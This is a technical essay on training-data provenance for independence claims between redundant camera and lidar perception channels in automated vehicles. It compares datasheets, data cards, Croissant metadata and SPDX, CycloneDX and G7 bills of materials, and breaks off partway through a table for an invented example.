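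The record should include each labeling guideline's history, because people seldom write a guideline from scratch. A team that moves to a new sensor may edit the old guideline, change its title, and keep the rules for doubtful cases. The two final documents can look quite different, and a text comparison may miss the rules they share. A one-line note naming the document the writers started from would show the connection. The record should also include supervisors' answers to labelers' questions, since these often become rules without appearing in the guideline.

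A pre-labeling model drafts labels that people then accept or correct. This saves a lot of work, but labelers may not notice what the model left out, and the errors they leave in place become training data. Developers also use one sensor to produce the labels for another. *To Go the Distance, We Built Systems That Could Better Perceive It* describes how NVIDIA trained a camera network to judge distances by treating radar and lidar measurements as the correct answers, because a reflected signal gives a precise distance. If a developer then paired such a camera network with a lidar channel, the two would be connected through the training labels, and a list of camera images would not show this.

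Even ordinary quality checks can make the channels less independent. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues), a guide from the trucking company Torc Robotics and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, recommends comparing data from different sensors to find timing errors and fill gaps in one sensor's stream. These comparisons improve each dataset, but if a developer uses lidar to decide which camera data are complete, an object that lidar misses may drop out of both datasets. The developer should record such comparisons along with the labeling tools.

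A pretrained base model is a network already trained on a large general dataset, which a developer then adapts to a narrower task. Two developers who start from the same base model inherit whatever it learned or failed to learn. Even perfect records kept by a developer may be insufficient, because they trace the model back only to a downloaded file whose publisher may not have listed the training data.

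Developers often use synthetic data, which come from simulators or generative models, for dangerous scenes that are hard to film, so a shared simulator is especially worrying. If its library of human figures contains no child on a scooter, both channels can lack that case even if their developers rendered completely different scenes.

### A claim of absence

An independence claim about data is a claim that two models have no shared ancestor. One shared ancestor is enough to disprove it, but proving it requires checking everything in both lineages. The claim succeeds only if three conditions hold.

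The records must be complete. Suppose a company traces 95% of channel B's training data and finds no connection with channel A. The remaining 5% could still be a copy of something in channel A's data, and it is unlikely to be a typical sample. Purchased data, old data and data from rushed projects tend to have the worst records, and unexpected connections are also easiest to overlook in such data.

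Each item must keep the same identifier across both sets of records. A vendor may change its name after a merger, and a dataset may be renamed when a customer converts it to another format. An assessor who compares the old name with the new one will find no match and may wrongly conclude that there is no connection. An assessor may also infer a connection that does not exist when two unrelated documents are both named "guideline v2". Company registration numbers and file hashes help, but re-encoding an image changes its hash, so the developer must also record the source of each converted copy.

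Finally, the claim needs a record of how far back the lineages were searched, because a statement that they are separate means little without that limit. A model's training datasets and starting weights are one step back. The sources, labelers and guidelines of those datasets, and the data that produced the starting weights, are two steps back. Another step may lead to a model that produced draft labels, and the next to that model's own training data.

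Let A(d) and B(d) stand for the sets of ancestors that lie within d steps of the two models. Comparing the recorded parts of these sets gives one of three verdicts:

- Shared: at least one ancestor is in both sets. The records need not be complete for this verdict, because one match is enough.
- Disjoint to depth d: both sets are completely recorded, with stable identifiers, and have no member in common.
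- Unknown: no match has turned up, but at least one set has a gap or an identifier that nobody can resolve.

If a record is missing, the finding is "unknown", never "disjoint". Assessors can easily confuse the two because a search for shared data returns no matches in either case.

It is best to give each part in the table its own verdict, because an assessor learns much more from these than from a single verdict for the whole system. For example, the recordings might be disjoint to depth three, the workforce unknown and the guideline shared. If a single verdict is necessary, it should be "shared" if any part is shared, and "disjoint" only if every part is disjoint.

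After a "shared" verdict, the developer can still argue that the ancestor is harmless. For example, two models might share a labeling tool that only lets people draw and save rectangles. The tool could cause the same error in both models, perhaps by discarding very small rectangles, but an engineer can examine it and rule this out. An engineer can't do this if the ancestor is unknown.

### What to do with "unknown"

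The cautious default is to treat "unknown" like "shared" and give the developer no credit for that part of the independence claim until it finds the record or produces other evidence.

A missing record should not count as evidence of separation, partly because that would reward developers for keeping no records. A company whose records revealed a common subcontractor would lose its independence claim, while one that kept no records would pass.

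The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. If an assessor wrongly refuses to credit independence, the developer pays for more tests or a new round of labeling. If the assessor wrongly credits it for the two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, the vehicles go into service with a claimed 100 million hours between joint failures. The true figure might be a million or less, and the first sign of the mistake could be an accident.

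One objection to treating unknown provenance as shared is that nearly every independence claim would fail. Hardly any developer has complete records, many models start from the same few public collections, and anyone who traces far enough back may find a common source. An assessor could then no longer distinguish a well-separated pair of channels from two copies of one model. Developers might also conclude that a second channel is not worth building.

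The default only affects the credit for independence. The second channel can stay, and it may still prevent many accidents, just as voting still helped the coding agents' programs. If each part is treated separately, a developer with six good records and one gap knows what to fix. It can have the affected data labeled again, remove them, or test for the error it is worried about. The developer and the assessor can also agree in advance on how far back to trace the data and why to stop there, so that a photograph in a distant common source does not invalidate the claim.

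The objection holds for the most ambitious claims. A safety case that multiplies two failure rates without any allowance for dependence will usually fail under this default, and probably should, because the developer has not shown that the failures are independent. But an intermediate figure between full credit and none is possible, and safety engineers already calculate one for hardware.

### The hardware checklist

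Part 6 of IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, contains a checklist for redundant hardware channels. An engineer goes through questions about how the channels were built and how people look after them. For example, do their cables run along separate routes? Did different people design them without communicating during the work? Do different people maintain them at different times? Each measure in place earns points, and the total determines β, the fraction of a channel's failures that the engineer must assume will affect the other channel as well. For a pair of channels, the standard's values are:

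| Points | β for logic units | β for sensors and final elements such as valves |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to under 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to under 70 | 2% | 5% |
| under 45 | 5% | 10% |

If a channel fails at rate λ, the rate of joint failures from common causes is β × λ. An engineer can estimate β from drawings, procedures and staffing records without observing any joint failures.

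Under the scheme, a measure that the engineer cannot confirm earns no points, so poor documentation raises β. Even the worst score gives a β of 5% or 10%, so the developer can still claim some benefit from the second channel. A perfect score never brings β down to zero. With the best value for sensors, 1%, the pair whose channels each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail jointly once in a million hours, ten times as often as the goal of once in 10 million hours allows.

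This calculation only illustrates the scale, because the checklist covers hardware failures, not errors a model has learned. No comparable checklist appears to exist for training data. The table of records above would supply most of the questions, but the values of β would be hard to set. Engineers have long experience of cables, relays and valves, but nobody seems to have collected figures on how often a common subcontractor or guideline leads to joint failures. The hardware ceiling of 10% may be much too low, since Gottschalk and colleagues' letter classifiers shared 62% of their errors even with separate training images.

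A checklist without numbers would still be useful because the developer would have to answer every question and the assessor could see which answers have no supporting document.

### What the safety standards ask about data

Standards for automated vehicles call for evidence about training data, mainly about its quality. The discussion below of UL 4600, ISO 21448, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 relies on a short review by Schmitt and colleagues. The standards themselves may contain more detailed requirements.

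Schmitt and colleagues report that section 8.5.3 of UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, requires developers to use "acceptable data" to train and check a model. Section 8.5.2.2 calls for arguments that the checking follows best practice and evidence that safety-related tools are used with suitable rigor. An assessor could reasonably ask about labelers and labeling guidelines under the acceptable-data requirement, but the review does not mention an explicit requirement to record them.

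ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. One of its annexes describes the need to analyze the offline training process. ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests analyzing possible failures at the process level but gives little guidance on how to do so. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for analyses to ensure that developers apply engineering rigor and best practices throughout the training pipeline. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the standards mention the need for systematic assurance but don't prescribe techniques for it.

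The ISO 26262 requirement closest to the independence question is dependent failure analysis, which looks for causes that can affect two elements at once. This requirement does not necessarily extend to records of training data. The standard's software process assumes that people write the program, and the review cites earlier work by Salay and colleagues that identified gaps in this process for machine learning. An analyst could list a shared dataset or labeler as a coupling factor under the standard's general terms, but would have to think of it unprompted and find the records elsewhere.

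As Schmitt and colleagues describe them, the data requirements apply to one model at a time and help an assessor decide whether a dataset is good enough for its purpose. The developers of two channels could therefore use the same dataset and each meet the requirements. To compare the channels, an assessor has to explicitly request records for both, in a form that can be searched for matches.

The method that Schmitt and colleagues propose could accommodate such a comparison. It adapts process failure mode and effects analysis, a manufacturing technique, to a training pipeline of eleven steps, from requesting data to studying the model's behavior in service. For each step, a team lists possible failures and scores each for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to decide which failures to address first. A team with redundant channels could add to each step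 the possibility that the other channel relies on the same source, person, document or tool. Where no record exists, this failure would be hard to detect, so it would get a higher priority.

### An invented example

Consider an invented pair of channels that detect pedestrians for an automated vehicle. Channel A is a camera model, and its developers trained it on dataset A2, which has 400,000 frames. A2 includes all of an earlier release, A1. Channel B is a lidar model that learned from 120,000 sweeps, each of which is one complete scan of the surroundings. The channels come from separate teams, who obtained their labels as follows:

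| Data | Who made the labels | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Channel A: the frames of A1 | Vendor V1, using workforce W | G-A v2 |
| Channel A: the rest of A2 | Vendor V1, using workforce W | G-A v3, a revision of v2 |
| Channel B: 70,000 sweeps | Vendor V2, which subcontracts to workforce W | G-B, edited from G-A v2 |
| Channel B: 30,000 sweeps | A camera model trained on A1 drew draft labels, and V2 corrected them | G-B |
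| Channel B: 20,000 sweeps, bought from outside | No record | No record |

The channels in this pair share several ancestors, but a safety case could truthfully state that they use different sensors, datasets, labeling vendors and guidelines. Comparing only those names would not reveal the shared ancestors. The contracts with V1 and V2 do not reveal workforce W, because V2's arrangement with W is in a subcontract. The origin of G-B appears only in its revision history, not on its title page.

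Suppose G-A v2 had a rule that labelers should skip anyone sitting on the ground, and v3 removed it after a complaint. The revision would have corrected the newer part of A2 but not the labels of A1, unless someone went back and changed them. G-B was based on v2, so it would contain the old rule unless an editor noticed it. The camera model that drew draft labels for the 30,000 sweeps would have learned the rule from the labels of A1. V2's correctors would then have worked from drafts without seated people, under a guideline that also excluded them. Channel B would have received the omission through both the drafts and the guideline, although its training data contain no camera frames.

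The 20,000 purchased sweeps make up a sixth of channel B's data. The seller supplied no session log or labeling guideline for them and did not identify the labelers. Until the company traces those sweeps or retrains channel B without them, it cannot call the channels disjoint, even if it replaces every other label in both channels using new workers and a new guideline for each.

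## Datasheets and data cards

Developers can describe how they made a dataset in several standard forms, including datasheets, Google's Data Cards, CrowdWorkSheets and the machine-readable Croissant format. Their designers mainly wanted to help people choose suitable data and use it responsibly, not to help an assessor compare the data behind two channels. A developer may well offer one of these documents as evidence of provenance, so the assessor has to know which of the records needed for an independence claim it is likely to contain.

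### Datasheets for datasets

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed similar datasheets for machine-learning data. Dataset creators would answer a set of questions, reflecting on their choices and assumptions as they did so, and the answers would help prospective users decide whether the data suit their task.

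A secondary aim of datasheets was to let researchers who can't get a dataset build another with similar characteristics. The new dataset shares no data with the original, but it may repeat the original's categories and omissions. The original therefore counts as an ancestor of the new dataset when judging whether channels trained on the two are independent.

The questions in a datasheet fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing/cleaning/labeling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The dataset's creators should read them before collecting any data, so that they notice problems early, and then answer each group at the relevant stage. For example, they answer the composition and collection questions once collection is complete, and the distribution and maintenance questions before they give the dataset to anyone, even inside their own organization.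 Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the answers, because the creators would then not have to reflect on their work, and say that some questions are less relevant to product teams that build internal datasets for proprietary models. The makers of two commercial safety channels would be such teams.

Several datasheet questions could reveal that two datasets share a source. Creators name the team that made the dataset, the organization it worked for and, if the data are a sample, the larger set they came from. They describe every external resource the dataset relies on, including other datasets, and state whether archived copies exist. They also state whether any of the data were inferred from other data, for example by a model. An honest answer should reveal whether a model pre-labeled the data.

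The questions about people are weaker. One covers who took part in data collection, such as students, crowdworkers or contractors, and how much they were paid, but it belongs to the collection group. The labeling group has only three questions besides a space for comments: whether the creators did any preprocessing, cleaning or labeling, whether they kept the raw data, and whether the software they used is available. No question covers who labeled the data, what instructions the labelers followed, or which version of those instructions applied. A conscientious creator can add these details to the description of the labeling, but one who names just the drivers, the cameras and the type of label has still answered every question properly.

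In a January 2020 draft of *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues wrote that they did not intend datasheets for data provenance or version tracking, or as proof of a dataset's composition. They dropped those sentences from the final version, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021, but did not change the labeling questions.

### Open questions instead of a checklist

After product teams at two large American technology companies tried out an early set of datasheet questions, Gebru and colleagues reworded them to discourage yes/no answers. In the template that Microsoft distributes, they explain that they did this so that dataset creators would provide sufficient information. They also say that the questions "are not intended to serve as a checklist" and invite creators to add, revise or remove questions to suit their circumstances.

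Open questions suit the original purpose because they prompt more reflection than checkboxes and can bring out peculiarities of a dataset that a list written in advance would miss. But they also make it harder for an assessor to compare two datasets, because their creators can answer the same question at different lengths, in different words and about different things.

The wording doesn't always prevent short answers either. Many of the questions still begin with "is" or "was" and rely on a follow-up such as "if so, please provide a description". The datasheet in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of ways to write instructions for language models, gives only "Yes" as the answer to whether a repository links to work that uses the dataset, and doesn't identify the repository. That matters little for a collection of research papers, but a plain "Yes" to the question about labeling would be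 useless in a safety case.

### Google's Data Cards

A data card is a shorter, more structured document. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes two years of work with 12 teams at Google, which produced 22 cards and a template covering 31 themes. Each block in the template has a title, a question and a space for an answer, and some blocks offer a list of choices.

The data card themes come closer than the datasheet questions to what an independence claim needs. They include the data's original upstream sources, the differences between versions, how people labeled the data, and "adjudication policies", which cover labeler instructions and the rules for settling disagreements. In the annotation section, the creator picks a workforce type, such as employees, contractors, crowdsourcing or outsourced teams. The creator also gives the number of annotators, their locations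 and their training, and names platforms and tools "wherever possible".

The template has no field for the name of the labeling firm. It has one for a brief summary of the labeling instructions, with links where possible, but not for their full text or version. This is a serious limitation because the rules that cause shared errors are usually small, and a summary can omit them. For example, "annotators drew a box around each pedestrian" could describe a guideline that includes people sitting on the ground or one that excludes them.

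Pushkarna and colleagues distinguish questions by level of detail. Broad questions, such as those about the type of workforce, are easy to answer but not very useful. The most detailed questions, about decisions and policies, were the hardest because teams had to put into words what they knew only implicitly. One team had labeled the apparent age of people in 100,000 boxes drawn on 30,000 images. Nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable or what criteria annotators had used for the label. The team traced the high rate to the 30% of boxes that covered less than 1% of their image. The card was useful because it prompted questions about a labeling rule, and an assessor would want the same to happen for each of two channels.

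The study also found that teams often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template. This led to "identical but inaccurate responses", and errors in the first card spread to the copies. An assessor who finds the same labeling description in two cards therefore can't be sure whether the datasets share a guideline or one card was copied from the other.

Teams also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. Readers in the study wanted to know whether missing information was proprietary or unknown, but "N/A" in a card's answer about subcontractors might mean that there were none, the team never found out, or the team preferred not to say. An assessor should treat it as "unknown" until someone explains it.

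### CrowdWorkSheets

In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) treat annotators as not interchangeable, citing evidence that annotators' backgrounds affect even tasks that look objective. In work by Aroyo and Welty, medical experts were more likely than laypeople to report wrongly that a text expressed a medical relation, because they already knew the relation was true. Two datasets with the same labelers can therefore share a systematic error even if no one was careless.

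Their framework has questions on five stages: formulating the task, selecting annotators, choosing a platform, analyzing the results, and releasing and maintaining the dataset. Developers state which annotation platform they used, how they chose annotators, how much they paid them, and how individual answers became the final labels. They also explain how communication with annotators influenced the work, which could reveal unwritten rules that began as supervisors' answers.

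Díaz and colleagues' question about pay is also useful. In the earlier railway example, a subcontractor paid workers by the image, and they skipped people who were hard to see. The answers to the question would not identify the subcontractor, but they might show that both sets of labelers had the same incentive to hurry.

CrowdWorkSheets is the only one of the four formats that asks for "the precise instructions that were provided to annotators". It does not ask for the instructions' version number, earlier versions or source documents, but another question, on how the developers chose the wording, may lead them to explain where the instructions came from. In the paper's invented case study, developers label 20,000 tweets for toxicity. They answer the question about wording by saying that they took an existing definition of toxicity from earlier research, and they use a four-point scale that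 someone else had defined. Any other dataset that adopted the same definition would share this ancestor, and the answer is specific enough for an assessor to find it.

The case study also shows a gap in the question about instructions. The developers tried several versions of the wording in small pilot studies, then linked only to the final text. That is sensible when the pilot labels are thrown away, but if a team revises its guideline halfway through a large labeling project, the final text applies to only some of the labels.

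The framework covers annotators as a group, through how they were selected and any available statistics on their backgrounds. It does not cover which people labeled which items, and Díaz and colleagues warn developers against accidentally making annotators identifiable.

### Croissant in 2026

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks and standards, publishes Croissant, a metadata format for machine-learning datasets. A Croissant file describes a dataset in a form that software can read, so search engines can find the data and training tools can load it. The Open Data Institute (ODI) counts over 800,000 datasets with this metadata on the hosting site Hugging Face.

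MLCommons published version 1.1 of its *Croissant Format Specification* on January 29, 2026. Every Croissant file must include the dataset's name, description, license, creators and publication date, and should include a version number. It may also use the "sameAs" field to point to another web page that represents the same dataset, which helps when a dataset circulates under several names. MLCommons strongly recommends a checksum (file hash) for each file in a versioned dataset.

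The 1.1 specification also adopts PROV-O, a standard World Wide Web Consortium vocabulary for recording where data came from. ODI describes how data portals can use it to publish the whole lineage of a dataset. If both developers recorded their sources this way, with the same identifiers, a program could search the two records for shared sources.

Croissant can also link individual examples across datasets. MLCommons illustrates the format with PASS, a collection of images without people. Each PASS record has a hash computed from YFCC-100M, a large public collection of photos and videos. If another dataset also drew on YFCC-100M and kept these hashes, a program could list every image the two share, even if both teams had renamed, resized and re-encoded their copies.

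Labeling information is in an extension for responsible AI, which ODI describes as optional. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), version 1.0, defines 20 fields, including the source of the raw data, the annotation platform, descriptions of the annotation task and workforce, the annotators' demographics, and the software that produced any machine labels. There is no field for a guideline's version or origin. The specification lists traceability as one of seven uses, but MLCommons did not focus on it for this release.

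Nineteen of the 20 fields hold text, and the other holds dates. A program can find the annotation description in every file, but it can't tell whether two descriptions concern the same guideline. MLCommons recommends values such as "Surveys" or "Web Scraping" for the type of data collection, but the specification's own example for a set of satellite images of burned land gives the number of scenes and bands instead. The raw-data field in the same example is more useful. It names the satellite product and its version, and the group whose maps supplied the labels, so a careful reader could trace both.

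Some developers now have a strong reason to complete these fields. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues write in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers for this large machine-learning conference will see a flag on submitted datasets whose files lack the metadata. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* shows authors which fields are present. Such a check can find empty fields but can't establish whether the completed ones are true.

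### The formats compared

The table shows which of the records needed for an independence claim are covered by each of the four formats. "Partly" means that the format has a question or field for some of the record. None of the four formats is a form for describing models, which is one reason the row on base models is empty.

| Record | Datasheets | Data Cards | CrowdWorkSheets | Croissant with responsible-AI fields |
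|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording sessions | Partly: equipment, dates | Partly: collection methods | Not asked for | Partly: description, dates |
| Outside datasets, with release and subset | Partly: external resources | Partly: upstream sources | Not asked for | Partly: optional provenance links |
| Labeling vendor or platform | Not asked for | Partly: platform if possible | Asked for | Asked for |
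| People who did the labeling | Not asked for | Partly: type, number, location | Partly: selection, background | Partly: background |
| Text of the guideline | Not asked for | Partly: summary | Asked for | Partly: task description |
| Guideline's origin and earlier versions | Not asked for | Not asked for | Partly: choice of wording | Not asked for |
| Labeling tools and pre-labeling models | Partly: software, use of model guesses | Partly: tools, machine labels | Partly: platform | Partly: tools, machine labels |
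| Pretrained base models | Not asked for | Not asked for | Not asked for | Not asked for |
| Synthetic data | Partly: collection software | Partly: collection method | Not asked for | Partly: collection description |

A developer who completed all four documents could name the model behind a set of draft labels, for example in Croissant's field for annotation software. But none of the documents has a question or field for the data that trained that model or for a subcontractor's name. Two of the formats include the name of the vendor or platform, which is the fact most likely to differ between two channels that look separate.

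### Two honest datasheets

The invented camera and lidar channels share a workforce, their guidelines have a common ancestor, and dataset A1 influenced both. If each team filled in a datasheet honestly and even volunteered the name of its labeling vendor, the answers, shortened, might read as follows.

| Question | Channel A: camera | Channel B: lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the dataset? | The camera perception team | The lidar perception team |
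| What does it contain? | 400,000 camera frames of street scenes | 120,000 lidar sweeps of street scenes |
| Does it rely on external resources? | No | No, although 20,000 sweeps came from a commercial supplier |
| Who collected the data? | Company drivers | Company drivers and the supplier |
| Was any labeling done? | Yes. Vendor V1 drew boxes around pedestrians, following the team's guideline. | Yes. Vendor V2 drew boxes around pedestrians, following the team's guideline. For 30,000 sweeps, V2 corrected drafts from a detection model. The supplier's sweeps came with labels. |
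| Will older versions remain available? | Yes. A2 includes all of A1, which stays in the archive. | There are none. |

Every answer is true, but the names of the teams, sensors, datasets and vendors all differ, so an assessor who compares the answers finds no overlap. No question covers subcontractors, so the answers omit Workforce W, which the lidar team may never have heard of. Each team mentions its own guideline, but neither has a reason to mention that one began as an edited copy of the other.

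The datasheets do contain two warnings. Channel B's team mentions an unnamed detection model and a purchase from an outside supplier. Asking what data had trained the model would soon lead an assessor to A1, and asking about the supplier's labels would reveal that no record exists. The right verdict at this stage is "unknown", but a quick reader could easily conclude "disjoint".

The questions in CrowdWorkSheets would help with the guidelines, but the answers could mislead the assessor. The labels of A1, which is part of channel A's training data, still follow an old rule to skip people sitting on the ground. Channel A's team would probably supply G-A v3, its current version, which no longer contains that rule, and channel B's team would supply G-B, which may still contain it. From these documents, the assessor would conclude that the channels differ on seated people, overlooking the old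 rule's effect on A1.

### Limits of written answers

The most obvious limit is that datasheets and data cards are written in free text, so a person has to read both documents and recognize that "our annotation partner in Nairobi" and a company's registered name refer to the same firm. This is possible for two datasets but soon becomes unmanageable with dozens of sources on each side, each with its own sources.

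The team that needs the independence claim also fills in the datasheet, and without lying it can leave out a detail that nobody requested. In their 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues warned that a datasheet may expose its owner to legal risks, including the accidental release of proprietary information, so there is some pressure to write less. Outside reviewers can correct only part of this. Pushkarna and colleagues at first gave each new card two reviewers who did not know the dataset, and found their comments speculative and often impractical. A scoring guide produced better comments, but the guide measures how useful the card is to its readers. A reviewer who sees only the card still can't discover an omitted fact, such as a vendor's use of a subcontractor.

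A third difficulty is that each document describes one dataset. Google's template includes questions about other datasets, but only about which data a user can safely join with the one on the card. Evidence that two datasets combine well is almost the opposite of what an independence claim needs, since datasets combine most easily when they share categories and conventions.

Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet when a dataset changes, but the new datasheet doesn't have to identify which examples or labels came from the old release. Google's data card template has a section for changes between versions, but Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams preferred to write cards for new versions rather than old ones, often because they had lost the knowledge needed to document earlier versions.

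MLCommons handles versions more precisely, but only for files. The PASS example has a single checksum for an entire archive of images, so adding one image would change the checksum, and A1 would match nothing if it were packed inside a larger archive. For datasets that grow continuously, MLCommons advises developers not to change the version number just because new data arrive. The records for two models trained six months apart could therefore list the same version even if the models learned from different data.

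Some of these gaps are easy to fix because creators can add questions to the datasheet template. A developer with redundant channels could ask each team which organizations, including subcontractors, employed the people who labeled each batch. It could also ask for the exact file for each version of the guideline, the document its writers started from, and the name and training data of any model that drew draft labels. Both teams would have to use the same identifiers, and each answer should cite the contract or log that supports it. In the invented pair, both datasheets would then list workforce W, guideline G-A v2 and dataset A1, provided that V2 disclosed its subcontract. The answers for the 20,000 purchased sweeps would still be missing.

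## Bills of materials for datasets and models

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, including each one's supplier, version and subcomponents. When someone discovers a security flaw in a component, companies can search their lists for every product that contains it. A data bill of materials similarly records datasets, their origins and the relations between them.

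For an independence claim, the advantage of a bill of materials over a datasheet is that software can do the comparison. Each component has an identifier and links to other components. The datasheets of the invented camera and lidar channels had no names in common, but software that followed every link from each model could trace both back to dataset A1. This works only if the format has a field for each link and the developers filled it in.

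The general rules for software already suit this kind of search. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, recommends that each component have its own bill of materials, so that a reader can trace a product to its parts and each part to its contents. The revision also adds a hash for every component and puts new emphasis on explicitly marking unknown information.

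### The SPDX fields

Two formats for bills of materials are in wide use, SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is an open standard from a Linux Foundation project. Version 3.0.1 (SPDX, 2024), published in December 2024, covers AI models and datasets as well as software. SPDX groups its fields into profiles, and the AI and Dataset profiles first appeared in version 3.0 in April 2024.

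*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a working group chose the new fields. The group held 82 meetings with 92 participants, including developers, lawyers and researchers, and considered 103 candidates. It added a field only if the field served the purpose of the bill, the group had a way to represent it, and the members agreed that it was necessary. The final specification has 36 new fields. The AI profile has 20, five of them mandatory, and the Dataset profile has 18, six of them mandatory. The two profiles add up to 38, presumably because two fields count toward both.

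The group put adoption ahead of completeness. It made a field mandatory only if real projects were likely to have the information and regulators or auditors were likely to want it. SPDX's *Dataset* profile has only two rules that apply to the profile as a whole, both about licenses. Each dataset must have exactly one "declared" license and exactly one "concluded" license, which is the one that whoever writes the bill judges to apply.

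The other dataset fields include the originator, download location, collection process, sensors, preprocessing, known biases and noise. Rajbahadur and colleagues list no field specifically for labelers or labeling guidelines. Practitioners may not have wanted one. The researchers interviewed ten people from outside the working group, without showing them the proposed fields, and do not report labeling among the categories of information the interviewees wanted.

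SPDX records links between components as separate entries called relationships, each with a type. The "trainedOn" type connects a model to its training data, and "testedOn" connects it to its test data. For a dataset and its source, "contains" can show that the dataset includes the source, while "hasInput" and "hasOutput" can show which data went into a processing step and which came out. The "originatedBy" field identifies the dataset's maker.

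Developers can also record the same facts in ways that a search would miss. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* is a free-text field for describing the training process, and its examples include the source and quality of the training data. If one team enters a dataset as a "trainedOn" link and the other mentions it only in this text, a program that follows links will find it only in the first team's record.

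The working group's early drafts tracked the lineage of models and data separately. After discussions at a conference in Japan in 2022, the group concluded that separate tracking would hinder adoption and merged the two into a single field, "dataCollectionProcess", a choice that particularly affects independence claims. For energy use and performance measures, by contrast, the group replaced free text with structured values after a question about whether software could query those fields. A program can therefore compare the electricity two models consumed more easily than how developers collected their data.

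### CycloneDX and current versions

The other format, CycloneDX, comes from OWASP, a software security foundation. Its current version, 1.7, is also the second edition of Ecma International's standard, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). It covers machine-learning models and can record "formulation", the process that produced a component. Ecma International's *Overview* describes a machine learning bill of materials that combines an inventory of models and datasets with a standard form of model card, a short document about a model's purpose and performance. OWASP published its *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* in March 2026, and CycloneDX is preparing version 2.0.

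SPDX 3.0.1 appears to be the latest final version. A release candidate for 3.1 has been out since January 2026, but the SPDX project warns that some features may still change. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, lists new profiles for safety, hardware and supply chains, revised AI and Dataset profiles, and 76 relationship types, up from 59. Rajbahadur and colleagues say the update will also track fine-tuning, so that developers can record which existing model they trained further. ISO is considering version 3.0 as a draft international standard.

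Rajbahadur and colleagues describe SPDX and CycloneDX as comparable in their core capabilities and say organizations choose between them based on their priorities. If the makers of two channels choose different formats, an assessor has to convert one bill to the other format before comparing them, and a free-text description in one may have no exact equivalent in the other.

### The G7 minimum elements

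In May 2026 the G7 cybersecurity agencies, with the European Commission, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It recommends what to include, and developers can use any format. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorted the elements into seven clusters. The datasets cluster has ten: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship and license.

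"Dataset provenance" covers the creator, the sources or contributing organizations, the collection method (such as web crawling or a commercial agreement), and the preprocessing, curation, postprocessing and labeling steps. For synthetic data, it also covers the generation method. Labeling steps appear only in the column of examples, which the working group calls illustrative. A developer can describe these steps by writing "two rounds of manual labeling, then a quality check." The group has no separate element for who did the labeling, which firm employed the labelers, or which version of the guideline they followed.

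"Dataset dependency relationship" is mainly a list of the software that developers used to create, modify and maintain the dataset, such as labeling and filtering tools. The working group adds that it should reflect how a dataset "may be largely derived from another dataset". In the invented example, a model trained on A1 drafted the labels for 30,000 of the lidar channel's 120,000 sweeps. That share is too small for the lidar data to count as "largely derived" from A1, but a quarter of the labels is enough for a model to learn systematic errors.

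The working group asks that a model's description include its lineage, such as the earlier model that developers fine-tuned or used for distillation (training one model on another's outputs). This covers pretrained base models, for which datasheets and similar formats have no field. If both channels started from the same published weights, two carefully completed bills of materials could reveal it.

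The working group states that the elements "are not mandatory" and do not create requirements, standards or legislation, although some jurisdictions may require some of the same information by law. It also recommends that the author sign the bill digitally. The signature shows who signed the bill and that nobody altered it afterward, but not that the entries are complete.

### What a hash proves

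The G7 element for a dataset's hash is the most exact of the ten and the easiest to overrate. SHA-256, a common hash algorithm, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and any change to the file gives an unrelated result. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Different hashes therefore don't show how similar two files are.

Matching SHA-256 hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical. The two invented channels have 520,000 images and sweeps between them, and the chance that any two different files in a collection of that size share a hash is about one in 10⁶⁶. If the hashes don't match, the files differ, perhaps by a single character. The table shows how ordinary changes affect a copy of a dataset of image files and one label file, packed into an archive.

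| Change to the copy | Hash of each image | Hash of the label file | Hash of the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the archive | Same | Same | Same |
| Rename the images inside it | Same | Changes if it lists images by name | Changes |
| Crop the images | Changes | Changes if box positions move | Changes |
| Correct one label | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Add new images and labels | Same for the old images | Changes | Changes |

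The G7 group's example is a hash "over the dataset file", which corresponds to the last column. This hash differs between A1 and A2, although A2 contains every frame of A1. Hashing each image separately would reveal the overlap, so an assessor should ask both developers for their full lists of image hashes. The number of matches is a minimum, because cropped or re-encoded copies have different hashes.

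Matching hashes can also be misleading, though less often. If developers store each frame's labels in a separate file, and the file is empty when nobody is in view, all the empty files will have the same hash, whoever made them. An assessor who found thousands of matching label files would have to open a few before concluding that the datasets had a common source.

Both bills also have to use the same hash algorithm, because different algorithms give different hashes for the same file. The G7 group's list has an element for the algorithm in its model cluster but not in its dataset cluster, so developers who follow the list exactly could supply two dataset hashes that an assessor cannot compare.

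### Bills of materials for the invented channels

Suppose the two teams in the invented example complete all ten G7 dataset elements honestly, and vendors V1 and V2 happen to use the same labeling program, here called BoxTool 4. The lidar team calls its dataset B1. The bills, shortened and with invented hashes, might look like this.

| Element | Channel A: camera | Channel B: lidar | In common |
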